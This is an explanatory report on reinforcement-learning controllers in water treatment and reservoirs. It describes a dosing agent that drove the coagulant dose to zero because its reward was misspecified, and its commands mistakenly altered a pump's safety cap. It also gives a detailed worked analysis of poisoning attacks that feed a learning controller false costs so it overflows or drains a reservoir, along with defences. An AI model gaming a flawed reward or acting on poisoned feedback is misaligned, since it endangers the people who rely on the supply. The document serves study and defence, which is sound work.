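The University of Alberta's *AI pilot project aims to make water treatment greener, more efficient* (October 2020) describes a small plant that its researchers were running inside the town's water treatment works, with the town and an engineering company. According to *ISL Adapt*, from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), everything the small plant treated went into the sewer, so no experiment could affect the supply. Learning controllers rarely have a setting where they can make mistakes with real water.

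The project's most detailed research papers are about prediction, with no control. Janjua, Shah and colleagues (2023) used 480 sensors that report every second. For each chosen sensor, the program estimates

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, o_{t+k+1}$$

where $o$ is the sensor's reading. This is the same discounted sum as in a Q-value, with a sensor reading in place of the cost, so algorithms from reinforcement learning can estimate it. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the readings of roughly the next 100 steps dominate. The program chooses nothing and changes nothing in the plant.

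Janjua and colleagues found that a predictor which kept learning after deployment was more accurate than one frozen after training. Changes in the river explain the difference. In winter, clean water flows under the ice. In spring, meltwater brings mud and organic matter, and heavy rain does the same in early summer. Sensors also get dirty, and their readings jump when staff clean them. A controller frozen in March would have to treat unfamiliar water in May. But a controller that keeps learning changes after its engineers test it, so the plant needs fixed limits that apply to every version.

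In *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026) still work on prediction. They ask how to choose settings for a learning program, such as how quickly it learns, without trying them out on the plant. They built models of the plant from its 2022 to 2024 logs and tested the candidate settings on those models. The most realistic models replayed similar past moments, and their simulated membrane pressure still resembled the real readings over 30,000 steps. Neural network models tended to break down after 50 to 100 steps.

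Since the program took no actions, the models never had to predict the effect of changing the chemical dose, which is the kind of prediction the hotel simulator got wrong. Their success is therefore good evidence for this way of choosing a predictor's settings, but much weaker evidence for a controller.

### Drayton Valley: a controller that stopped dosing

The master's thesis *Improving Water Treatment Using Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2022) describes an agent that had already run on the small plant, where it set the coagulant dose in the winter of 2021. Operators normally choose the dose with jar tests, trying different amounts on samples of river water, and then add some extra for safety. Every three seconds the agent could raise, lower or hold the dose, up to a maximum of 10 millilitres a minute.

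Under the first reward, the agent lost 1 point for each millilitre per minute of the dose and 114.3 points for each unit of cloudiness in the filtered water above the permitted 0.3. In all five runs it cut the dose to zero. The river was so clean under the ice that the filtered water stayed within the limit even at zero dose, which made zero the best choice under this reward.

Liu later learned from engineers and operators that the reward had left out free chlorine, the disinfectant left in the water, which regulations strictly control. Coagulant also removes organic matter that would otherwise use up chlorine, so a policy with a perfect score could have let the chlorine fall too low. The agent was allowed to choose a dose of zero, and a limit on the dose range would have prevented this only if it had included a minimum above zero.

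The penalties were also wrongly weighted. The original reward deducted 10 points for a full dose of coagulant and about 9 for cloudiness of 0.38. With a muddier river, a policy that used less coagulant and broke the cloudiness limit could have outscored one that dosed fully and met it. The revised reward deducts 1 point for a full dose and at least 5 for any breach, so within a single step, no reduction in coagulant can outweigh a breach. It also adds a penalty based on an organic-carbon sensor, as a rough stand-in for chlorine, because the small plant has no chlorine sensor after the filters.

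A third fault was in the wiring between the agent and the pump. The pump's controller held two numbers, an ordinary dose setting and a maximum. It worked out the real dose as 10 times the setting divided by the maximum, and ran the pump at its full 10 millilitres a minute if the maximum was the smaller of the two. By mistake, the agent's commands went to the maximum. With the ordinary setting at 2, the arithmetic gives:

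| "Maximum" written to the pump controller | Real dose (mL per minute) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 |

Lowering the "maximum" raised the dose. The agent could still learn to use this reversed control, and the experiment appeared to work, but the number it was changing was meant to cap the dose. If a learned controller can change a safety limit, that limit no longer protects the plant from the controller. Liu corrected the error by sending commands to the ordinary setting.

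The improved agent had a harder task and learned little. Carbon readings start to respond to a change in dose after about 30 minutes and take about three hours to settle. When the agent made a decision every three seconds, it made about 600 before seeing any effect and could not easily tell which of them had caused it. It had not improved after ten hours. It seemed to do better with one decision every three minutes, but Liu had only one run and no baseline, and warns that luck or cleaner river water could explain the gain.

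### In the town's own plant

In October 2024, members of the Alberta group founded a company, RL Core, to sell such controllers. *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world* (Hemmadi, 2025), an article on the Canadian news site The Logic, reported that by June 2025 RL Core's software was controlling equipment in the town's plant. The software adjusts the chemicals used to treat the town's tap water and how often the plant washes its filters. The control is closed-loop, meaning the software's choices go straight to the equipment.

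According to RL Core's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent*, the agent cut chemical costs by 13 per cent, and the plant now responds to changes in river water in about an hour instead of 12. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* gives the same 13 per cent and adds that the plant wastes 15 per cent less water in backwashing. Neither account explains how the comparison allowed for differences in river water, which strongly affect how much coagulant is needed, or reports how many times the agent reached a limit or an operator stepped in.

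A second agent controls the strength and length of the cleaning pulses. RL Core reports in *Drayton Valley Backwash Agent* that, after ten months, water passed through the membranes 25 per cent more easily than through those in a second line of filters. Another agent ran that second line until September, so the 25 per cent is not a clean comparison with the plant's staff. The filters were about to pass their rated life of ten years, and a new set costs $3 million, so each extra year would save about $300,000.

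The company's main safeguard is a set of hard limits. Revan MacQueen, an engineer there, explains in Amii's *How do we ensure AI makes safe choices?* (2025) that before an agent goes live, the company and the operators agree on strict bounds for chemical concentrations, pump speeds, stress on equipment and the like, and the agent makes its adjustments within them. Hemmadi reports that the software runs on servers at the plant, which should make it harder to reach from outside than the web-facing control panel at Risevatnet. In June 2026 the company, now spelling its name RLCore, launched RLTune, which lets operators widen the limits step by step as their trust grows and override it at any time.

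RLCore's founders don't recommend leaving its water system tool unattended. In WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, chief executive Ganesh Rao gives the example of a big football game, when an operator knows that the load on the plant will rise but the agent does not. Co-founder Martha White adds that the agent does not learn directly from operators' actions when they take over. After an override, the agent may therefore repeat the choice that made the operator step in.

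The company's systems are active in three water and wastewater plants in Alberta and British Columbia, according to Amii's *From Research to Reality*. Agreed limits are a sound first safeguard, but the zero dose on the small plant shows that a dose can be within them and still be wrong for the river's condition that day.

### Software that advises dam operators

In August 2026 Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described dispatching software for the reservoirs around Ningbo, a city on China's east coast. An AI forecasting model calculates how a flood would develop in five to ten seconds, down from five to ten minutes with the old calculation. Every five minutes the software recommends, for 16 flood-control reservoirs at once, how much water to release, how much to store later, and how much room will be left when the flood peak arrives. Dispatchers then adjust the releases.

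The article attributes the speed to forecasting and does not mention reinforcement learning. A fast forecast with an ordinary search for the best release would fit the description equally well. A similar system began work in July 2026 on the Yalong River in Sichuan. Lin reported for the Chinese news service ECNS that its AI model forecasts water, wind and sun to help plan power generation. The system extends the inflow forecast from 15 days to 60. Lin's article does not mention reinforcement learning or gates that move without a person's order either.

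Ningbo's reservoir control is roughly at the stage Google's data centres had reached in 2016, when software made recommendations and people carried them out. Google's operators asked for automation because carrying out the recommendations was tedious. Dispatchers who receive a new recommendation for 16 reservoirs every five minutes may also come to want automation, or may approve the recommendations without checking them. Their approval adds safety only if they have information that the software lacks, such as a phone call from someone at the dam. The operator who stopped the last pump at Taum Sauk had only the faulty readings.

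### What a dam cannot copy

Cooling gives a learner quick and plentiful feedback. In the commercial buildings, it made nearly 300 decisions a day, and most consequences appeared within a quarter of an hour. If a bad setting warmed the building, switching back to the old control rules could cool it again. Some data-centre faults, such as the overheating that worried Meta, are more serious, but they also leave time for a monitor to act. Mistakes in treating drinking water are harder to correct, because a dose can take up to three hours to have its full effect and a plant can't recall water that people have already drunk.

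A reservoir controller also makes many routine decisions, but the most important ones come during floods, which are rare. Its mistakes can also cause harm after it has been replaced. Suppose a learned policy has kept the invented reservoir full to sell more power, and staff lose confidence in it on the morning of the three-day storm. The old rules would need four dry days to make room for the storm water, so the town floods as it would have under the learned policy. Switching back protects the town only if something triggers it several days before the flood, such as the lake rising above its permitted level for the season.

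A filter like the one in the commercial buildings would also fail on the second and worst day of that storm. The dam must then release at least 59 million cubic metres to keep the lake within its capacity, but at most 20 million to keep the river within its banks. No release meets both limits, so the filter would reject every action and the controller would hand over to the old rules at the height of the flood. An engineer can avoid this by ranking the limits in advance, with protecting the dam ahead of protecting the river banks, but someone then has to decide beforehand which people the dam may flood.

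Learned controllers are also harder to test on reservoirs. Alternating controllers daily worked in the buildings because two hours were enough to clear the effects of the previous one. A large reservoir carries water from one season to the next, so a fair test would have to switch controllers each year. After thirty years, each controller would have run for fifteen flood seasons, and fifteen seasons without a failure would rule out only failure rates above 18 per cent a year.

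Engineers could learn more from shadow mode at a dam than at a hotel. The water balance gives a good estimate of where the lake would have stood with a different release, because the release hardly affects the inflow unless the operators of a dam upstream respond to it. Nobody can calculate as precisely how warm a hotel room would have been with a different valve setting. Engineers could run a policy beside the real operators for years, with the plant's real gauges, late data and wrong forecasts, and track the lake level it would have produced. They would also see when the policy would have left the lake too full for a storm, even if no storm came.

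## Falsified costs at a three-level hydroelectric reservoir

Some controllers keep learning after they are installed on real equipment. The one in the commercial buildings retrained every day on the results of its own decisions. Such a controller learns from the cost it receives after each step, so an attacker who can alter that cost can change what it learns without tampering with the equipment. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, Huang and Zhu (2019) calculated how much an attacker would have to falsify the costs and applied their analysis to a model hydroelectric reservoir with three water levels.

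### What the attacker knows, changes and wants

In the model, the attacker sits between the plant and the controller. The controller reads the true water level and its commands reach the valve unaltered, but after each step the controller receives a false cost $\tilde{c}$ instead of the true cost $c$.

Huang and Zhu classify attackers by what they know. An "omniscient" attacker knows the probabilities of moving between states, the true cost of every action in every state, and everything that has happened so far. A "peer" knows only what the controller knows, an "ignorant" attacker sees only past costs, and a "blind" one sees nothing. Attackers also differ in what they can change. One may be able to replace a cost with any number, while another can shift costs only by a limited amount or only at certain water levels.

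Huang and Zhu mostly analyse an attacker who wants to teach the controller one particular policy, the target policy, while falsifying the costs as little as possible. Other attackers might simply want the plant to run as badly as possible.

Huang and Zhu call an attack "stealthy" if the false cost is always the same for the same state and action. If keeping the valve shut at a full lake really costs 30 and a stealthy attacker reports an income of 6 instead, the attacker has to report 6 every time. They describe such attacks as hard to detect, and a program that looks for different costs in identical situations will miss them. But the attacks need not be stealthy in the ordinary sense, since an operator who read in the log that a full lake with a closed valve was earning money would have good reason to investigate.

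### Why the learning still settles

Q-learning treats a consistent false cost like any other cost, so the controller in effect learns the best policy for a reservoir with the same water but different costs. Huang and Zhu prove that the Q-values converge if the false costs are bounded and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

The proof depends on the discount factor $\beta$. If any two tables of Q-values are updated with the Q-value equation and the same false costs, the costs cancel when one result is subtracted from the other, and the difference between the tables shrinks to at most $\beta$ times its previous size. Because $\beta$ is below 1, repeating the calculation brings every starting table towards the same final one. An engineer therefore can't tell from the Q-values settling whether the costs were true. The attacker also wants them to settle, on values that produce the target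 policy.

The same reasoning limits the damage. Suppose that the attacker changes no cost by more than $\delta$, and let $D$ be the largest resulting error in any Q-value. A Q-value is one cost plus $\beta$ times an average of later Q-values, so its error is at most $\delta + \beta D$. Since $D$ is itself one of these errors, $D \le \delta + \beta D$, which gives

$$\|\tilde{Q} - Q\| \le \frac{\|\tilde{c} - c\|}{1-\beta}$$

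The double bars stand for the largest change in any single entry of a table. With $\beta = 0.8$, as in the reservoir example, an error of 1 in the costs can change a Q-value by at most 5. Huang and Zhu (2020), in *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning*, restate this result as "No Butterfly Effect", because a tiny falsification cannot cause a huge change in the Q-values. They had tested the bound in their earlier paper on 100 random falsifications, each adding between 0 and 10 to every cost, and all stayed within it. In another example, they shifted the reservoir's six costs by up to 2. The largest change in a Q-value was 5.68, within the bound of 10, and the policy stayed the same.

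A tiny change in the Q-values can still change the policy, though, if two actions are nearly tied. For this reason there is no general safe distance between one policy and another, and Huang and Zhu measure from the plant's true Q-values instead. Let $D^\dagger$ be the distance from the true table to the nearest table in which the target policy's action has the lowest Q-value at every level. A falsification has to move the table at least that far, and each unit of falsified cost moves it by at most $1/(1-\beta)$. A successful attack therefore needs

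$$\|\tilde{c} - c\| \ge (1-\beta)\,D^\dagger$$

The robust region consists of all falsifications smaller than this. An attacker limited to these falsifications can never teach the controller that target policy, however long the attack lasts. Each target policy has its own robust region, so a plant well protected against one harmful policy may be poorly protected against another.

### The reservoir

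The model reservoir has an inflow, an outlet through a turbine, and a second outlet that releases water without generating electricity. Huang and Zhu let the controller operate only the turbine valve, which is either shut or open. They assume the following costs and probabilities, in which a negative cost is income from electricity.

| Lake level | Valve | Cost | Chance of full next | Chance of middle next | Chance of low next |
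|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Shut | 30 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Full | Open | −5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Middle | Shut | 6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Middle | Open | −10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Low | Shut | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Low | Open | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The 30 is the cost of overflow. Once the lake is full, it stays full as long as the valve is shut, because nothing else in the model lets water out.

Solving the Q-value equation with these numbers gives long-run totals, under the best policy, of −26.61 from a full lake, −27.19 from the middle level and −19.12 from the low level. The Q-value of opening the valve at a full lake, for example, is

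$$-5 + 0.8 \times (0.3 \times -26.61 + 0.7 \times -27.19) = -26.61$$

while shutting it gives $30 + 0.8 \times -26.61 = 8.71$. At the middle level, opening (−27.19) beats shutting (−15.47). At the low level, shutting (−19.12) beats opening (−15.30). These figures agree with the paper's. The safe policy is therefore to open the valve at the full and middle levels and shut it at the low level, so that the lake refills.

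The attacker's target policy differs only at the top level, where it keeps the valve shut. The two Q-values there, 8.71 and −26.61, are 35.32 apart. The nearest Q-table that yields the target policy sets both to their midpoint, −8.95, which moves each by 17.66. This is the distance used in the paper, and it gives a robust radius of $(1 - 0.8) \times 17.66 = 3.532$. Huang and Zhu conclude that an attacker who can falsify a single cost by no more than 3.5 can never teach the controller to keep the valve shut when the reservoir is full.

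### How large the lie really has to be

An attacker who stays within 3.532 is certain to fail, but one who goes slightly beyond it may also fail. Huang and Zhu do not calculate how much is enough for this target. The figures below are not in their paper and come from solving its equations with the numbers in the table.

Suppose an attacker changes only the overflow cost, to some number $x$. If the controller keeps the valve shut at a full lake, the lake stays full and the same cost recurs at every step, for a discounted total of $x/(1-0.8) = 5x$. Opening the valve has a discounted total cost of −26.61, so shutting it becomes the better choice when $5x$ is below −26.61, which means $x$ is below about −5.32. The attacker must therefore turn a penalty of 30 into a reward of more than 5.32, a change of about 35.32, or ten times the robust radius.

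An attacker who can falsify all six costs can spread the change among them. Adding the same amount to every cost never alters the best policy, because it adds the same total to every policy's cost. Lowering the overflow cost by 17.66 and raising the other five by 17.66 therefore has the same effect on the best policy as lowering the overflow cost alone by 35.32.

No smaller limit on the changes would be enough. Huang and Zhu's second theorem gives the exact condition for a target policy. The attacker takes the false costs and works out the long-run cost of following the target policy from each level. At every level, a single departure from that policy, followed by a return to it, must then appear to cost more. If this is true of every possible departure, the controller learns the target policy, and otherwise it does not. For the valve at the full lake, the condition comes to

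$$\tilde{c}(\text{full, open}) + 1.10\,\tilde{c}(\text{middle, open}) + 0.90\,\tilde{c}(\text{low, shut}) > 3\,\tilde{c}(\text{full, shut})$$

With the true costs, the left side is −15.97 and the right side is 90, a shortfall of 105.97. An attacker who may change each cost by up to $\delta$ can raise the left side and lower the right side by $3\delta$ each, so $6\delta$ must exceed 105.97, which requires $\delta$ above 17.66. The smallest falsification that works, measured by the largest change to any one cost, is five times the robust radius.

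The radius is conservative because the general bound allows each falsified unit to count again at every later step, up to five times in all. Much of that repeated effect is the same for both actions, and the policy depends only on the difference between them. The gap between the radius and the changes an attacker needs widens as $\beta$ approaches 1. At $\beta = 0.999$, the value in the Bansagar study, the radius for this reservoir would shrink to about 0.017, although the attacker would still need changes of about 17.3. A small radius is therefore poor evidence that a controller is easy to attack.

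The attack is simple if the attacker can change the overflow cost freely. The next table compares the Q-values the controller learns from the true costs with those it learns when the attacker reports an overflow cost of −6 and leaves the other five costs unchanged.

| Lake level | Valve | Q-value, true costs | Q-value, overflow reported as −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Shut | 8.71 | −30.00 |
| Full | Open | −26.61 | −27.97 |
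| Middle | Shut | −15.47 | −17.41 |
| Middle | Open | −27.19 | −28.16 |
| Low | Shut | −19.12 | −20.09 |
| Low | Open | −15.30 | −16.07 |

The falsified costs change the preferred action only when the lake is full. Under the learned policy, a lake that starts at the middle or low level fills after ten steps on average, then stays full at a true cost of 30 a step. The log would show a cost of −6 a step, which is an income of 6, whereas the safe policy earns 4.66 on average. A manager who judged the controller by its reported costs would see its earnings rise by more than a quarter. A check on the size of the reported costs would not help, since −6 is well within the true range of −10 to 30.

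The paper's later examples use an overflow cost of 9 instead of 30. The safe policy and its long-run totals stay the same because a controller that follows this policy never incurs the overflow cost. The attacker still has to push the cost below −5.32, but now needs to move it by only 14.32, so the robust radius falls from 3.53 to 1.43. Using the paper's radius of 3.532 with its later Q-values would therefore overstate the protection. An overflow cost of 300 would raise the radius to about 30.5, which would help against an attacker who can only make small changes to the costs, but not against one who can replace them.

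At the low level, the two Q-values are only 3.82 apart. If the attacker reports an income just above 3.82 for leaving the valve open when the lake is low, the controller will leave it open and the lake will never refill. This takes about a ninth of the change needed to make the lake overflow, and it would suit an attacker who wanted to cut off the water supply.

### Lies that change from step to step

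Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, call Huang and Zhu's attack a restricted version of the problem, because the false cost depends only on the present state and action. Their attacker can also watch the learner's Q-values and use them to choose each false cost. They derive a threshold below which this attacker cannot force the target policy, and a higher one above which a successful attack certainly exists. For this reservoir, their formulas give thresholds of 3.53 and 31.8. The lower one equals Huang and Zhu's radius, so that guarantee holds even if the attacker reports different false costs for the same state and action.

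Zhang and colleagues found in their experiments that attacks also succeeded somewhat below the upper threshold, and they conclude that the thresholds are not tight. At the reservoir, the exact requirement for a consistent falsification is 17.66, which falls between the two thresholds.

Adjusting the lies mainly saves the attacker time. Zhang and colleagues set up chains of 3 to 12 states, gave every attacker the same generous limit, and counted the steps before the learner took up the target policy. The number of steps grew roughly exponentially with chain length for consistent lies, but only in proportion to it for adjusted lies. At a dam, each step may take hours, so a slow attack could last for months and give staff more opportunity to notice it.

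### False costs at one level, a wrong decision at another

An attacker who can set all six costs can teach the controller any policy. Huang and Zhu illustrate this with a target that shuts the valve at the full level and opens it at the other two. They choose false costs of 3, 2 and 1 for the three target actions, and then set the remaining costs high enough to satisfy the condition. (They print 10.86 for opening the valve at the full level, where their formula gives 8.4, but either number works.)

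The paper's third theorem covers an attacker who can falsify the costs at only some levels. For the attack to succeed, the true cost of departing from the target policy at each level beyond the attacker's reach must exceed a sum that includes the falsified costs from the other levels, weighted by factors that depend only on $\beta$ and the transition probabilities. If the attacker can choose false costs that make all these sums as low as necessary, the target policy is attainable whatever the true costs are. If not, the attack may still work for some true costs and fail for others.

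With the same target, an attacker who can falsify costs only at the full level can always succeed. The reported overflow cost has a negative weight in the conditions at both lower levels, so a high enough value satisfies them both. The attacker then reports an even higher cost for opening the valve at the full level. In this example, the true overflow cost of 30 is already high enough for the lower levels, so the attacker only needs to report a cost above about 112.7 for opening the valve, instead of the true −5.

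A smaller false cost for the same action is enough to make the controller drain a nearly empty reservoir. If the attacker reports any cost from 35.2 to 112.7 for opening the valve at the full level, the controller still opens it there, but it now also opens it at the low level, even though the costs reported at that level are true. Shutting the valve at the low level lets the reservoir refill until it eventually reaches the full level, where both actions now appear to have high costs. Opening the valve at the low level keeps the reservoir low indefinitely at zero cost, so the controller learns to prefer it.

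Huang and Zhu point out that false costs at the middle level can have the same effect. Reporting a cost above 1.42 for opening the valve there, instead of the true −10, is enough to keep the valve open at the low level.

An attacker can also make the controller hold a full lake by falsifying the costs at the middle level and leaving the overflow cost true. For example, the attacker could report costs of at least 170 for opening the valve at the middle level and 75 for shutting it. Holding the full lake costs 30 a step, or 150 in all, but opening the valve now leads to a middle level that appears to cost more than 200, so the controller keeps the valve shut. Guarding only the overflow penalty would not prevent this. An attacker who can falsify only the costs at the low level can't make the controller hold a full lake, however large the false costs are. From the middle level, the controller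 can always avoid the low one by shutting the valve, and the true costs of doing so are too small to make holding the full lake worthwhile.

### How much carries over to a real dam

The model has three water levels and one valve with two positions, and its costs are illustrative, so the radius of 3.532 does not apply to any actual plant. To calculate the radius for a real plant, an engineer would need its true Q-values, which depend on transition probabilities that Q-learning does not require. An engineer could estimate the radius in a simulator, but errors in the simulator would cause errors in the safety margin.

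*Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (Huang, Huang and Zhu, 2021) describes the attacker in the 2019 paper as knowing almost everything about the learning process. The exact calculations require that much knowledge, but a crude attack requires far less. Any reported overflow cost below −5.32 would work here, so an attacker who knew only that negative numbers mean income could try −10.

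Later theoretical work also drops this assumption. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an attack that starts with no knowledge of the environment or the learning algorithm. The attack requires only that the algorithm be "no-regret", which roughly means that its average shortfall against the best policy shrinks towards zero. The attack still provably comes close to the best one known for a fully informed attacker. Keeping the plant's model secret therefore gives an operator little protection.

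Huang and Zhu's proofs, like the standard one for Q-learning, apply only to a controller that stores its Q-values in a table. They do not guarantee the bound or the robust region for a neural network, and attacking a network might take either more or less falsification than attacking a table.

The attack also requires a controller that is still learning from costs that someone else can alter. Most published reservoir policies learned in simulators that calculate the cost themselves. Falsifying the cost after training has ended would not change a policy, because it would no longer be learning from that cost. The exposed controllers are those that keep learning on site. An attacker can also falsify stored records before training begins, which is a separate problem.

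The attacker also needs lasting access. Falsifying costs does harm more slowly than opening the valve directly, as the intruders at Risevatnet did, so it makes sense mainly where the valve commands are better protected than the cost data, or where the attacker wants the damage to look like the controller's own mistake. The controller would also have to try shutting the valve at a full lake often enough to learn the false cost. A fixed rule that opened the valve whenever the lake was full would prevent this, and the lake would not overflow whatever policy the controller had learned.

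### Checking the cost against the water level

The most direct defence is to check each reported cost against the table. In this model, the cost depends only on the water level and the valve position, so a separate program could read both, look up the correct cost among the six, and compare it with the cost the controller received. The first time the attacker reported −6 for a full lake with the valve shut, the program would find that the correct cost was 30. This check would detect false costs whether the attacker kept them consistent or adjusted them.

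The controller could also calculate the cost itself, without an outside signal. Huang and Zhu note in the 2020 chapter that an attacker can then corrupt the cost only by falsifying the state the learning program observes, which at the reservoir is the water level. This attack is harder to hide, because other people and instruments can measure the level. But it also does more harm, because a false level misleads the controller's present decisions too. The program that recalculates the cost should therefore use a different gauge, preferably one of a different type. At Taum Sauk, all the lake sensors slipped together, and only the gauge at the power station gave a different reading.

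A controller that has only the cost signal can't do this check, whatever learning algorithm it uses. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* for a learner that may face any kind of corruption. They pair each possible world with one in which good states are bad and the corruption is reversed to match. The learner observes the same rewards in both worlds, so whatever it does, it does badly in at least one of them. At the reservoir, a controller that receives −6 at a full lake cannot tell whether holding the lake is profitable or someone has altered the number. Everitt and colleagues also find that richer data can sometimes solve the problem completely, by giving the learner evidence about a state's value from a source other than that state's own reward. A second gauge and a published table of costs provide such evidence.

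Limiting the range of accepted costs is a weaker check, but it blocks one form of the attack. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who want their total falsification to stay small over a long run. Such an attacker reports the true costs of the target actions and falsifies only the others, so it has little left to falsify once the controller adopts the target policy. At the reservoir, this would mean reporting the true 30 for overflow, more than 101 for opening the valve at the full level, and more than 6.3 for opening it at the low level. A controller that rejected costs above 30 would block this attack. The attacker could still report −6 for overflow, but would have to repeat that false report at every step while the lake stayed full.

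Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a test, for a broad class of problems, that determines whether an attack can succeed with so little falsification in total. Some problems are inherently robust, meaning that any successful attack needs falsification in proportion to how long it runs, even against a learner with no defences. In trials on three simulated control tasks, including a two-legged running robot, attacks failed in roughly nine out of ten cases that the test had classed as robust.

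Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that an attacker who can falsify only the rewards can force any policy if rewards are unbounded, but isn't guaranteed to succeed if they are bounded. This is a reason to reject impossible costs, but costs that look possible also need checking, because at this reservoir an attacker can make the lake overflow with costs that stay between −10 and 30.

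At a real dam, only part of the cost could be recalculated from the water level. The reward at Baba includes income from electricity, so a checking program there would also need the turbines' output and the price of power, preferably from sources the attacker doesn't control. Downstream flood damage is harder to check because nobody measures it at the moment of release. The program could compare the release with what the river can carry, but it would have to use a value for the damage agreed in advance.

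## Falsified cost data in other learning controllers, and the defences

The reservoir attack works on a table of six costs, but most controllers handle quantities that vary smoothly, such as a water level or a gate opening, and no table can list all their values. *Reinforcement Learning for Linear Quadratic Control is Vulnerable Under Cost Manipulation* (Huang and Zhu, 2022) studies the same kind of attack on linear-quadratic control, a standard engineering method for holding a system near a desired point.

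"Linear" means that effects are proportional, so doubling the extra release doubles the drop in the lake. "Quadratic" means that costs grow with the square of the error and of the effort, so a lake 2 metres from its target costs four times as much as a lake 1 metre from it. With a single error $x$ and a single action $u$, the cost of a step is

$$c = D x^2 + d\,x + E u^2$$

where $D$ is the price of error and $E$ the price of effort. The term $d\,x$ tilts the cost towards one side and is normally zero. The best policy for such a problem is always a straight line, $u = Kx + k$. The number $K$ sets how strongly the controller reacts to an error, and $k$ is a constant push that moves the point where the system settles.

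An attacker can exploit the tilt. Suppose $x$ is the height of a lake above its target in metres, $D$ is 1, and the attacker alters the costs as if $d$ were −2. The reported cost of error, $x^2 - 2x$, is lowest at $x = 1$, so the controller learns to hold the lake a metre too high. It holds that level as steadily as it would have held the target with unaltered costs.

### A vehicle that stops in the wrong place

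Huang and Zhu's example is a simulated vehicle that moves in three dimensions and should come to rest at the origin. The learner works from 400 stored records of states, actions and costs, collected under random controls. It uses them to estimate how the vehicle moves and what the cost formula is, then computes the best policy.

The attacker changes only the recorded costs and wants the vehicle to stop at the point (1, 0, −1), which the paper treats as dangerous. Finding the smallest change that achieves this is a convex problem. Any weighted average of two sets of false costs that both produce the target policy also produces it, so a search can't settle on a change that is only locally the smallest. An ordinary solver finds the smallest change or shows that no change would work, and the attacker needs only the records.

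The false costs left the learned reactions to error unchanged to four decimal places, but they moved the constant push from practically zero to (0.58, −0.04, −0.53). With that push, the vehicle settles at about (0.995, −0.014, −0.980), where its true cost is about 2 per step instead of nearly zero. The attacker changed the cost data by 2.296 per cent, measured as the overall size of the changes relative to the overall size of the costs. This amounts to a typical change of 0.11 on a typical cost of 4.8.

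A small percentage like this partly reflects how widely the records range. Suppose a lake's records cover levels spread evenly up to 10 metres either side of the target, with a cost equal to the square of the error. Tilting the costs enough to move the target by 10 centimetres changes them by about 2.6 per cent, and moving it by a metre changes them by about 26 per cent. The percentage for a given shift is smaller when the records include more extreme levels, but even a small shift can matter. At Taum Sauk, a shift of 30 centimetres used up half the remaining margin.

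Huang and Zhu also attacked a controller that learned while it ran. After 22 rounds of updating, it settled on nearly the same wrong policy. This attacker had to know how the vehicle moved, whereas the attacker with access to the stored records could estimate this from the records.

### Policies that no false costs can teach

An attacker who controls all six costs at the three-level reservoir can teach the learner any policy. The linear-quadratic learner is harder to mislead because it accepts only cost formulas with a positive weight on control effort and no negative weight on error. Huang and Zhu give exact conditions under which a target policy is optimal for some formula of this kind. No falsification of the costs can teach a policy that fails these conditions.

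In the lake example, suppose each action changes the level by exactly the chosen amount. The best policy under any permitted cost weights then corrects some fraction of the error at each step, so $K$ lies between −1 and 0. A policy with $K = -1.5$ would move the lake from 1 metre too high to half a metre too low, then to a quarter of a metre too high. The level eventually settles, but correcting the whole error at once would take less effort and leave less error, so this policy is not the best under any permitted cost weights.

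Huang and Zhu also rule out every policy that lets errors grow. With discounted costs, this is true only if errors don't grow when left uncorrected. If an uncorrected error grows by 2 per cent a step and the discount factor is 0.9, reporting a very high cost for control effort can teach the controller to leave the error almost alone. Errors in a lake's level don't grow on their own in this way, but errors in some machines do.

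These limits apply to how the controller reacts to errors, not to where the system settles, so an attacker can leave $K$ unchanged and still choose any constant push by tilting the costs. The paper also proves that a small falsification changes the policy by at most a roughly proportional amount. But when a controller chooses actions from a table, a tiny falsification can reverse the choice between two nearly tied actions.

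Falsifying the recorded states is more dangerous than falsifying the costs. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) describes an attacker who alters the state measurements that engineers later use to design a controller for a linear system. The attacker doesn't know the design method and aims to make the system unstable under any controller the engineers might build from the data.

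### Deep networks, stored data and simulators

Neural networks lack the simple formulas of linear-quadratic control, so most of the evidence about them comes from experiments. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues found that attacks on rewards achieved the attacker's goal in 97 to 100 per cent of the cases that their test had classed as vulnerable. They ran 100 cases of each class, with up to 20,000 rounds of training per case. The same task could fall into either class, depending on the representation the network had learned. A "robust" result therefore applies to one trained representation, and engineers would have to repeat the test after retraining.

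Offline learners are also vulnerable. In *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024) attacked several leading algorithms without knowing which one the victim used. They limited both the change to each record and the total change. In broad terms, their attack makes good policies look bad and bad ones look good.

*Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that developers train on shared data to which anyone can contribute. A dam owner would more likely use its own logs, so an attacker would need to break into the archive or work for a company that handles it. That is harder, but the records can sit in storage for years before anyone trains on them.

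Most reservoir policies learn in simulators, where protecting the reward may not be enough. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) shows that a malicious simulator can corrupt a policy without changing any reward. In its tests, this attack did as well as attacks that need access to the rewards on tasks with discrete actions, and better on tasks with continuous actions. The corrupted policies also behaved hazardously on real robots, although they otherwise performed well. A water utility that buys a simulator is therefore also trusting the supplier not to corrupt the policy.

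### Tests on infrastructure

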